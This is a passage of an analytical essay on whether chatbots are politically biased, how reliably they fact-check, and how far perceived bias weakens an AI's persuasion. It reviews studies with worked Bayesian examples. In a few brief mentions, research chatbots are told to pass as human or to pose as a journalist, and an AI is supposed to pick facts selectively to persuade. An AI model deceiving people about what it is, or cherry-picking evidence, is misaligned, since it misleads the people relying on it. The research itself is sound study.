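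People paid attention to the story because the American right had long complained about "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order applies to companies that do business with the government, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of their own models' political bias that autumn. Anthropic gave models pairs of prompts, one written from the left and one from the right, and used AI graders to judge whether each model treated the two prompts equally. eWeek's *Anthropic* lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

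Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, although Anthropic put two competitors slightly ahead of its own model. A bigger problem is that "unbiased" means different things in different tests. Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test at roughly the time Hall's raters thought it leaned furthest left. Both results could be right, since a model can treat left-wing and right-wing users equally and still give left-leaning answers to people who show no preference.

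Musk has promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to woke AI. Its default answers don't fit that image very well in either Hall's ratings or the *Post*'s test, but some of its behaviour has been extreme. In July 2025, after hasty changes by xAI, it called itself "MechaHitler".

Critics on the left have different worries. Some Democrats fear that the executive order will tilt AI to the right, and according to Briefly, its definition of bias favours the government's positions on contentious issues. The LessWrong post argues that exaggerated reports of left-wing bias could help the president force companies to skew their models in his favour. Others worry about who owns the models. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models tended to reflect the outlook of the companies and countries that built them. Grok and Arya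 seem to be at least partial exceptions, since both gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the *Post*'s test. But an owner can change a model at any time, so these results don't remove the worry.

### Do chatbots get the facts right?

A chatbot's lean on the death penalty is little evidence of whether it can tell a true report from a false one. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. For each story they asked a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at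 the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

Ordinary search results did worse than the chatbots at challenging the stories. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse still overall, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories while Bing's failed on most. Google replied that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure everyday accuracy, but people who ask a chatbot to check a suspicious post ask similar questions.

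NPR's test also helps estimate how much trust the chatbots deserve. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, where a source is either right or random, a source's reliability is the share of false claims it rejects minus the share of true claims it rejects. The chatbots rejected 75% of the false claims, but the share of true claims they would reject is unknown because the test included no true stories.

| True claims rejected | Trust deserved | Likelihood ratio of a "false" |
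|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 1/15 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 3/4 |
| 75% | 0 | 1 |

Ben's trust of 0.8 would be too high for these stories even if the chatbots never rejected a true one. Ann's 0.2 would be right only if they rejected more than half of all true stories. Both conclusions rest on averages over six chatbots and some deliberately difficult questions, and on counting every muddled answer as a failure. Comparisons of chatbots with human fact-checkers, such as those done for Grok and Perplexity, can cover true claims as well as false ones.

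Two pieces of work by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, show that the reliability of chatbots depends on the subject. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The errors were more mundane, such as giving an old figure as current or describing one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. But when Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, in an analysis published on August 28, several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its own checks. Chatbots therefore seem less reliable on fresh rumours, which are what people most often want checked on social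 media.

Other audits found much worse results, partly because they measured different things. A Forum AI study, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. This doesn't contradict NPR's result, because an answer can contain a wrong date and still reach the right verdict. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources.

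Reliability also changes as companies redesign their products. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots spread false information twice as often in NewsGuard's tests as they had a year earlier. Companies had given them access to the web and made them refuse fewer questions. Answering more questions gives a chatbot more chances to correct falsehoods as well as to spread them.

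### Partisan sites in election answers

A chatbot that searches the web depends on what it finds there. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit in *Politico* of how seven chatbots handled election questions involving 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, but told the reader that a site was partisan in only one. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source mentioned in the text was a partisan site.

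Novaknown lists the rates by chatbot, from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so these rates represent 17 answers and 7 answers, which is probably a real difference. The counts for the other five chatbots range from 9 to 13, too close together to rank.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. A Republican might reasonably find this suspicious, though NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more during that period. The chatbots may have cited whatever was available. The questions involved these sites, so the combined 48.2% probably overstates how often they appear in ordinary election answers. The audit also didn't measure whether the answers were false or whether anyone believed them.

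NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and readers who worry about chatbots' sources are potential customers. NewsGuard also supplied the false stories and fact-checks for NPR's test, but NPR scored the answers itself, and the chatbots did fairly well.

### Which differences in trust are justified?

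The opinion that chatbots are anti-reliable would do the most damage, but it has the least support. For a verdict of "false" to be a reason to believe a story, the chatbots in NPR's test would have had to reject more than three quarters of true stories. That is hard to reconcile with Full Fact's finding that chatbots answer many factual questions correctly. If two people polarize over a single verdict from one of these chatbots, at least one of them is probably badly wrong about how reliable it is.

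The belief that chatbots lean left has better grounds, at least for questions about values. There is also some reason to trust companies differently, since OpenAI's models seemed more slanted than Google's both to Hall's raters and in the *Post*'s test. But a left lean is a much weaker reason to distrust a chatbot's facts. NPR's test covered foreign propaganda and NewsGuard counted citations, so neither showed whether chatbots' factual errors favour one American party.

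Grok's usual answers don't match its image as the anti-woke chatbot, so that image is a poor reason for conservatives to trust it or for liberals to distrust it. Its erratic record is a better reason for caution, and applies equally to both groups.

People who trust or distrust "AI" as a whole overlook some of the largest differences in performance. In NPR's test, Google's search summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed on most of them, even though both appear at the top of a results page.

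## What happens to beliefs when the fact-checker is an AI?

An early experiment on AI fact-checks used ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web and is now badly out of date. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both groups, each participant saw the headlines alone, with ChatGPT's assessment underneath, with a button that revealed the assessment, or with a human-written fact-check.

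ChatGPT did well on the false headlines and badly on the true ones.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| "False" | 4 | 18 |

The AI's assessments didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Seeing the assessments lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, and giving people a button to view them changed it by less than half a point. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

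Nearly 16 of those 18 points came from people believing more of the true headlines, and the human checks hardly changed belief in the false ones. These participants mostly needed someone to confirm true news, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. We can't conclude that people listen to human fact-checkers and ignore AI ones, because a human who gave the same verdicts as ChatGPT might have done no better.

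ChatGPT influenced participants' beliefs even when it was wrong or unsure. Belief in the true headlines that it labelled "false" was about 13 points lower than in the control group, and belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about was 9 points higher. Averaged over the 20 headlines of each kind, these two effects make up about 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell.

ChatGPT's verdict was "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, so in this set an "unsure" was evidence that a headline was true, with a likelihood ratio of 6.5. But participants had no way of knowing that, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise in belief in the true headlines that received this verdict. The wording of the "unsure" responses may better explain their effect on belief. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it,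 and some people may have taken "possible" as mild support.

People who clicked the button to see an assessment were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly rejected. But participants chose which assessments to read, and may have clicked on stories they were already inclined to believe. The randomized comparison is a better guide to the button's effect, and it showed almost no difference.

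### Right and wrong verdicts from a newer chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave people a much better fact-checker. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web, began every answer with "true", "false" or "unverifiable", and cited sources. Each of the 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot for as long as they liked and rated it again.

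One version of the chatbot searched only left-leaning news sites and answered from a left-wing point of view. The other searched only right-leaning sites and answered from a right-wing point of view. In the first study, 412 people used each version for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one version and used it for all eight headlines. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

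| Headline and verdict | Everyone used both bots | People chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| True, labelled "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, labelled "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, labelled "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, labelled "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, labelled "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, labelled "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the AI wrongly labeled a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell at least as much as when it correctly labeled a headline false. The Bovens-Hartmann model predicts roughly this, since readers who can't tell that a verdict is wrong have no reason to lower their trust by less. Readers also trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust could drop by more.

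The model doesn't explain why a wrong "true" verdict had much less effect than a correct one. Perhaps the false headlines seemed implausible, or the bots had weaker evidence for them. Either would mean that people were judging the headline or the evidence as well as the verdict.

A verdict of "unverifiable" from the newer bots mostly lowered trust, whereas ChatGPT 3.5's uncertainty had raised belief in false headlines. This may be because the newer bots had searched the web. A search would usually find some report of a major political event if it had happened, so finding nothing is a reason for doubt. ChatGPT 3.5 had no access to the news, so its uncertainty was much weaker evidence that a headline was false.

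The averages from the first study also give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. A correct verdict on a true headline raises trust by 0.93 points and a wrong one lowers it by 0.96, so the bot has to be right slightly more than half the time to do any good. For false headlines the threshold is a bit over a third. This estimate ignores the "unverifiable" answers. ChatGPT 3.5 gave definite verdicts on seven of the true headlines in its experiment and got three right, which is below the threshold. The bots tested by He and colleagues labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot, the study and whether the headlines were true.

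Much of that accuracy came from the set-up. The researchers told both bots to cite one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes, whenever possible, and many of the headlines came from fact-checking sites. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models rated claims poorly when they relied only on their built-in knowledge, and that good evidence helped them much more than extra reasoning did. He and colleagues think their participants benefited when earlier participants hadn't because of live search, recent headlines and real conversation.

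People changed their beliefs a lot, but on average less than they should have. If we treat the trust scale as a probability and start from its midpoint, a rise of 0.93 points takes someone from 0.50 to 0.73, which corresponds to a trust of about 0.46 in the model. A fall of 0.78 points corresponds to about 0.39. The effect of the warning labels in Martel and Rand's experiments implied a trust of only 0.24. But the bots rejected at least 85% of the false headlines and at most 20% of the true ones, which justified a trust of at least 0.65.

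So these people could have become more accurate overall by trusting the bots more, but the wrong verdicts would also have misled them more. Changing how much they trust the bots can't solve both problems, so they would have to notice which verdicts were wrong.

The true effects may be somewhat smaller. There was no comparison group that re-rated the headlines without talking to a bot, and some participants may have changed a rating because they thought the researchers expected it. This would inflate the measured effects of both right and wrong verdicts.

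### Bots that lean left or right

He and colleagues tested whether people would dismiss a bot from the other political side. Participants saw lists of the outlets each bot used, with *The Guardian* and MSNBC on one and Breitbart and Fox News on the other. Most recognised which way each bot leaned, although they were never told that the bots were liberal or conservative.

Whether the bot was on the participant's own side made surprisingly little difference. Trust in true headlines rose negligibly more when it was, and there was no such effect for false headlines. After correct verdicts, liberals and conservatives both trusted true headlines more and false headlines less on average, so the two groups updated in parallel and by nearly the same amount.

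Political distance mattered in only one combination. In the first study, when a true headline was politically distant from the participant, a distant bot's "true" raised trust less than a "true" from a bot that seemed closer to the middle. For a headline four points from the participant on a seven-point political scale, each extra point of distance between the participant and the bot reduces the rise in trust by about 0.1 in the researchers' statistical model. Moving the bot four points further away would therefore reduce the rise by about 0.4 points, nearly half the average effect of a correct "true".

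A Bayesian who suspected the bot of a slant would respond the same way. Suppose a conservative's trust in the left-leaning bot is 0.4, and he thinks an unreliable left-wing bot would call 80% of headlines that help Democrats "true", but only 20% of those that help Republicans. A "true" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for a headline that helps Democrats and 4.3 for one that helps Republicans. Starting from 0.50, his belief would rise to 0.65 for the pro-Democratic headline and 0.81 for the pro-Republican one.

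But the same reasoning should apply when a bot rejects a headline. A left-leaning bot that labels a pro-Republican headline "false" is doing what a conservative would expect, so the verdict should count for less. He and colleagues looked for this effect with the false headlines and didn't find it. People may suspect a slant mainly when someone asks them to accept unwelcome news, or the single interaction they found may be partly due to chance.

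When people could choose a bot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot. This supports the idea that each side will get its own AI, although the pattern was weaker among conservatives.

Sorting did little harm here because a liberal with the left-leaning bot and a conservative with the right-leaning one usually got the same verdict in different language. Both bots drew on the same fact-checkers and were right about most headlines. The experiment doesn't show what happens when partisan bots give opposite verdicts, which in the models polarizes people more easily.

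There was one possible sign of a widening gap in the second study. Liberals and conservatives at first had similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After the bot they had chosen correctly labeled these headlines true, trust rose in both groups but ended up lower among conservatives. In random pairs of one liberal and one conservative, the liberal's rating would be higher about 17 percentage points more often than the conservative's. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives may have discounted answers that cited Snopes. They report no such gap in the first study, where the bots also had to cite fact-checkers, so having chosen the bot may also have mattered.

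### How often Grok and Perplexity contradict each other

X users can already choose which bot checks a claim. Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity in the February 2026 version of their paper and 1,555,275 in a September revision. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

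Users of both parties were more likely to ask about posts written by Republicans, and both bots, including Grok, which more Republicans use, were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. If unwelcome verdicts reduce trust, as they did in the earlier example of ten rejected claims, Republicans may trust Grok less the more of its answers they see. The data on who asks can't show whether this has happened.

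The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements, such as one bot giving a mixed verdict.

Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts they both rated, and this figure matters most for the model of two conflicting sources. If trust in the bots were unrelated to people's prior beliefs, a contradiction would polarize at most a quarter of reader pairs. Averaged over all the posts both bots rated, that is at most 3.4% of pairs per post. Party loyalty could raise that share, but only if Grok often affirmed Republican claims that Perplexity denied, and Grok's harsh ratings of Republican posts make this less likely. Most readers probably see only one bot's reply anyway.

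A later sample gave similar results. Of the posts Grok rated either "true" or "false" in January and February 2026, it rated 51.4% "true", according to *Fact-check?*. Researchers gave some of the same posts to a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts the model couldn't judge. These rates are much higher than 52.6%, mainly because they exclude mixed and undecided verdicts.

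The even split between "true" and "false" also matters because the human checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment helped mostly by confirming true news, but professional fact-checkers rate a claim as true in only 8% of their published verdicts. Grok's users get far more confirmation, and people seem to expect this. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, the median respondent chose a range of 45% to 54% when asked how often Grok answers "true" to such requests. The worked examples in which an unreliable chatbot says "true" half the time are therefore close to what people expect of Grok.

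Half of Grok's verdicts were "true", but those verdicts may not be right. Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The gap was smaller in the revised paper, which used 188 posts. One version of Grok, Grok-3, agreed with the humans 57.9% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. These figures are hard to turn into an error rate because fact-checkers often disagree about the right label. But they suggest that many replies on X are open to dispute, which is worrying if people follow wrong verdicts as readily as He and colleagues' participants did.

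### What changes when people know it is Grok

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to checks they knew came from Grok, but not to checks they knew came from Perplexity.

Renault and colleagues describe the responses to Grok as "polarized by partisanship". Political scientists often use that phrase when one party responds more than the other, so it doesn't establish that anyone moved away from Grok's verdicts. Neither the paper's abstract nor Rand's summary reports that either party did. Rand says that beliefs shifted towards the fact-checks overall, and that trust in Grok is also highly polarized.

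Unequal trust would be enough to produce the split. Suppose a Republican's trust in Grok is 0.6 and a Democrat's is 0.2, and both start with a credence of 0.50 in a false claim. After Grok labels the claim "false", the Republican's credence falls to 0.20 and the Democrat's to 0.40. Their responses differ a lot, and a gap has opened between them, but this is not polarization because both are now closer to the truth.

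The overall shift doesn't rule out polarization, since one group could have moved the other way. To check, we need to compare each party's average with that of members of the same party who saw no fact-check. Until someone shows that one party's average moved the wrong way, a widening gap without polarization is more plausible, because it doesn't require anyone to think that Grok is anti-reliable.

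The bots in He and colleagues' experiment cited Breitbart or MSNBC and argued from openly partisan positions, but they had no history, and people's political distance from them mattered little. Grok, by contrast, has a famous owner, a public image and a record of scandals. Its name seems to have divided people more than an obvious slant did, perhaps because they had formed an opinion of Grok before they read its answer. The two experiments measured different things, so this is only a guess.

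### Do conservatives prefer AI to human fact-checkers?

Many AI fact-checks carry only a general label such as "AI", and researchers disagree about who responds to that label. Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher ran two experiments with 370 social media users in total in the United States and Britain, using news from 2020 and 2022. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* reports that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both, and often relied more on the news outlet's reputation. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology.

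In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* (September 2025), Isolde Hegemann of the London School of Economics showed 1,450 Republicans an imitation of Facebook in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them misleading. Some posts carried a label that attributed the check to fact-checkers, other users or AI. Participants who engaged with at least one post reacted to, shared or commented on 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts. An AI label cut this by 2.3 percentage points, a label from other users by 2.1 and a label from fact-checkers by 1.0.

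Hegemann had predicted that AI would do worse than fact-checkers among Republicans, as it had in a 2020 study in which AI labels made them *more* willing to share false news. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), she suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. This is consistent with an earlier experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, in which labels attributed to AI worked better than other labels on people with little trust in news organisations.

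These results conflict less than they seem to. AI's advantage over fact-checkers in Hegemann's experiment was 1.3 percentage points, and a study of 370 people would have almost no chance of detecting a difference that small among its conservatives. Hegemann's experiment also had no Democrats for comparison, so AI's advantage might have been even larger among them.

The outcomes also differ, since Shan and colleagues' finding is about belief and Hegemann measured engagement. A Republican might stop sharing a labelled post out of embarrassment while still believing it, or might leave a comment attacking it, which Hegemann's measure would count as engagement. Her experiment is good evidence that AI labels slightly reduce Republicans' engagement with false posts from their own side, but weak evidence about whether they believe those posts.

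The meaning of "AI" has also changed since 2020. Participants in the earlier studies probably imagined an automated filter, while by 2025 many probably thought of a chatbot they used at work. If Republicans' opinion of AI improved in those years, both sets of results could be right. Their opinion could worsen again if AI fact-checkers become as closely associated with one party as human fact-checkers are.

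A Pennsylvania State University study helps explain why comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers have produced different results. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 Americans social media posts that an AI or a human fact-checker had flagged as false. The flags came with contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording, or no explanation. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports that overall trust in the two kinds of checker was about the same.

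Although the ratings were equal, participants held two opposite beliefs about machines. Those who saw AI as objective and precise trusted it more, while those who thought it lacked human judgement trusted it less. The task can change which belief has more influence. Participants trusted AI to spot suspicious language but preferred humans for piecing together evidence, and Liao and colleagues found that doubts about machine judgement were more likely when the checker relied on evidence. The same participants could therefore favour different checkers depending on whether an experiment shows them a bare label or a reasoned argument.

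Average trust in AI can be equal even when people disagree a great deal about it. If everyone thinks AI is precise but lacks judgement, they will all give its verdicts about the same weight. If half the population thinks it is precise and the other half thinks it lacks judgement, the average will look the same, but the two halves will change their beliefs by very different amounts after every verdict. DeVerna and colleagues measured individual attitudes to AI and found little evidence that these changed how much the assessments affected discernment. But a general liking for AI may not predict how far someone trusts one chatbot on one political claim, and ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure so often that it gave even people who liked it little guidance.

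## Does an AI's argument persuade people who think the AI is biased?

Someone who thinks a chatbot is biased can still check some of the reasons it gives for its verdict. Distrust should therefore weaken an argument less than it weakens a verdict given without reasons. How much less depends on what the reader can check and on how the AI chose its facts.

### Where trust enters an argument

Suppose an AI tells Ann and Ben that the claim about hospital cuts is false because the budget raises the grant for rural hospitals. One grant can rise while total funding falls, so this isn't proof. Say the grant had a 10% chance of rising if the budget cuts hospital funding and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The rise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 1/5 for the claim.

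If Ann and Ben can't look up the grant, they have only the AI's word for it. Suppose they think an unreliable AI would report a rise half the time, whatever the budget contained. For someone with trust *r*, the likelihood ratio of the AI's statement is then

$$\frac{0.1r + 0.5(1-r)}{0.5r + 0.5(1-r)} = 1 - 0.8r$$

The table compares this with what happens if Ann and Ben both look up the figure and find that it is correct. Ann's trust is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8.

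| | Likelihood ratios | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can check | 0.84 and 0.36 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.13 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| Both check | 0.20 for both | 0.70 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 0.24 |

Once people check an argument, their opinions of the AI no longer affect what they conclude from it. Some arguments don't need checking against outside facts, for example when the AI points out that two of Ann's beliefs contradict each other.

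But Ann's trust in the AI matters again if she suspects that it chose which facts to show her. Suppose the budget has ten items like the grant, which rise or fall independently, and the AI searched all ten for one that had risen. It would almost certainly find one if the budget didn't cut funding, but it would also find one 65% of the time if the budget did cut funding. The ratio is then about 0.65, and Ann's confidence that the budget cut funding falls only to 0.60, even though the figure was correct and she checked it herself.

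A longer list of facts helps only if the AI didn't have too many to choose from. If it found five rises among ten items, the ratio would be about 1/380, however hard it had searched, but with a hundred items the ratio would be about 0.98, because even a budget that cut hospital funding would nearly always contain five rises. Ann usually can't tell how many facts the AI passed over, and a language model can draw on a vast number of facts about almost anything.

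### Warning people that ChatGPT is against their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, measured how much less persuasive an AI becomes when people think it is biased against them. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that a job taken by an immigrant is one less for a citizen. Each participant had a three-round conversation about one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

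Participants first saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One was blank, one gave a general caution that AI systems can be biased, and a third warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. In this third version, Republicans read that the data contained a lot of material from the mainstream media and universities, while Democrats read that it contained a lot from cable news, X and conservative websites.

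The fourth screen added true but selective facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's re-election, and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump.

| Screen | Change in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
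|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1.20 | |
| General caution | about −1.2 | practically none |
| Warning about training data | −0.93 | 23% |
| Warning about training data and Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning also made people less likely to abandon a misconception altogether. Among those who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% abandoned it after the blank screen and 22.1% after the warning.

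People who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party moved towards its position on average, by nearly three quarters as much as everyone else. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in persuasion is 16% to 40%. The experiment randomly assigned the warning, so it avoids the main weakness of the warning-label studies, which could only compare people who already differed in trust.

The strongest warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose participants who had just endorsed a misconception, and some would probably have endorsed it less the second time even without a conversation. They had no group that skipped the conversation to measure this drop. If it accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in every group, the conversation itself moved people by 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the strongest one, a reduction of 34%.

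A one-paragraph warning is also a mild treatment. The strongest one lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and someone who has believed for years that ChatGPT is hostile might learn much less from it. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, includes instructions for the model to try to pass for a human, which may have made the warning easier to forget.

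People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more in the conversation, but showed little sign of becoming more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning. But learning that an adviser may be biased is a good reason to ask harder questions, so we can't tell from the extra arguing whether these people were reasoning badly.

The loss didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, though each group was too small for a precise comparison. In real life, the two parties may hear different warnings. Among participants who saw the blank screen, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against them. If a Republican and a Democrat both rated a misconception at 3, and only the Republican had heard the strongest warning, the Republican would end at 2.14 on average and the Democrat at 1.80. Both ratings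 would fall, but they would no longer be the same.

Whether that direction is towards the truth depends on the topic. DiGiuseppe and Robison relied on ChatGPT to determine what economists agree on. That seems safe enough for the effect of tax cuts on revenue, but it is partly a question of values whether the government should cut spending when money is short, as a household would.

A more hostile setting might reduce persuasion further. DiGiuseppe and Robison compare their result with an experiment by Jin Woo Kim on information about the Affordable Care Act. The information moved people by 6 percentage points in a calm setting, but by only 3 when Kim first reinforced their party identity and then presented the information rudely.

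### Conversations about conspiracy theories

People who believe conspiracy theories often distrust official sources, so they are a hard test for an AI that argues for the official account. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something else.

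On a scale from 0 to 100, people's belief in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was just as large two months later, whereas the effect of correcting invented news stories faded within a week.

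The conversations had a larger effect on people with more trust in generative AI and on people with more trust in institutions. But even among people with minimal trust in AI, Costello and colleagues estimated a typical effect of about 10 points. *Just the Facts* combined these two experiments with a third, totaling 2,594 people. The effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, and people one standard deviation below the average in trust still moved by 10.7 points. As in the model, people with less trust moved less but in the same direction, though nobody randomized trust in these experiments.

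*Just the Facts* changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out what made them work. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning and mostly used stories, analogies and emotional appeals. No other change made a clear difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points when they thought of the exchange as a debate.

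This result is compatible with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that knowing the AI has an agenda did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. Their experiment could reliably detect only losses of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect. A 28% loss would have been about 3 points, which the experiment would usually have missed. Both results are consistent with facts accounting for most of the persuasion and suspicion reducing it by perhaps a quarter.

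The 2024 conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, which left participants little time to look up the facts, so checking can't be the only reason the facts persuaded them. They must have taken many facts on trust, but they could compare some with what they already knew. For example, one conversation included the fact that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge. Anyone who has wondered why the flag looks extended in photographs can see that the rod explains it, even if they have a low opinion of the AI.

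### Who people think they are talking to

If an AI's arguments persuade by their content, they should work about as well when people think a human wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Some thought they were talking to an AI, and others were told only that their partner was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in ways that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected it was an AI.

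This result is weaker evidence against the importance of trust than it first appears. The experiment changed who people thought was making the argument, but if they trust experts and AI about equally, that change would make no difference even if trust mattered a great deal.

Two other experiments did find a difference. In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues had 1,690 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a false or unsupported belief they held. Each participant thought their partner was ChatGPT, an expert or another person taking the survey. Certainty in the belief fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view. The expert label worked significantly better than the fellow-participant label, but the ChatGPT label did not. Participants' opinions of how objective and knowledgeable AI is did not predict how much they learned from ChatGPT.

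Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, concludes that a message's content probably matters more than its source, but warns that the messages could become less persuasive if trust in AI declines. She also reports that the conversations were generally successful but didn't reduce certainty in beliefs associated with Republicans about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID vaccines.

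The largest label effect also came from an experiment about COVID. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who had negative views of the COVID vaccine. Talking to a chatbot labelled as AI lowered belief in a COVID conspiracy theory by 7 points. When the same chatbot posed as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, belief fell by 13 points. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

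Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of those given the human label, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. If the 87 had changed their views only as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the human label's advantage would shrink from 6 points to 4. If they hadn't changed their views at all, it would be less than 2. Participants also rated their partner's neutrality after the conversation, so some may have called their partner neutral because they had been persuaded.

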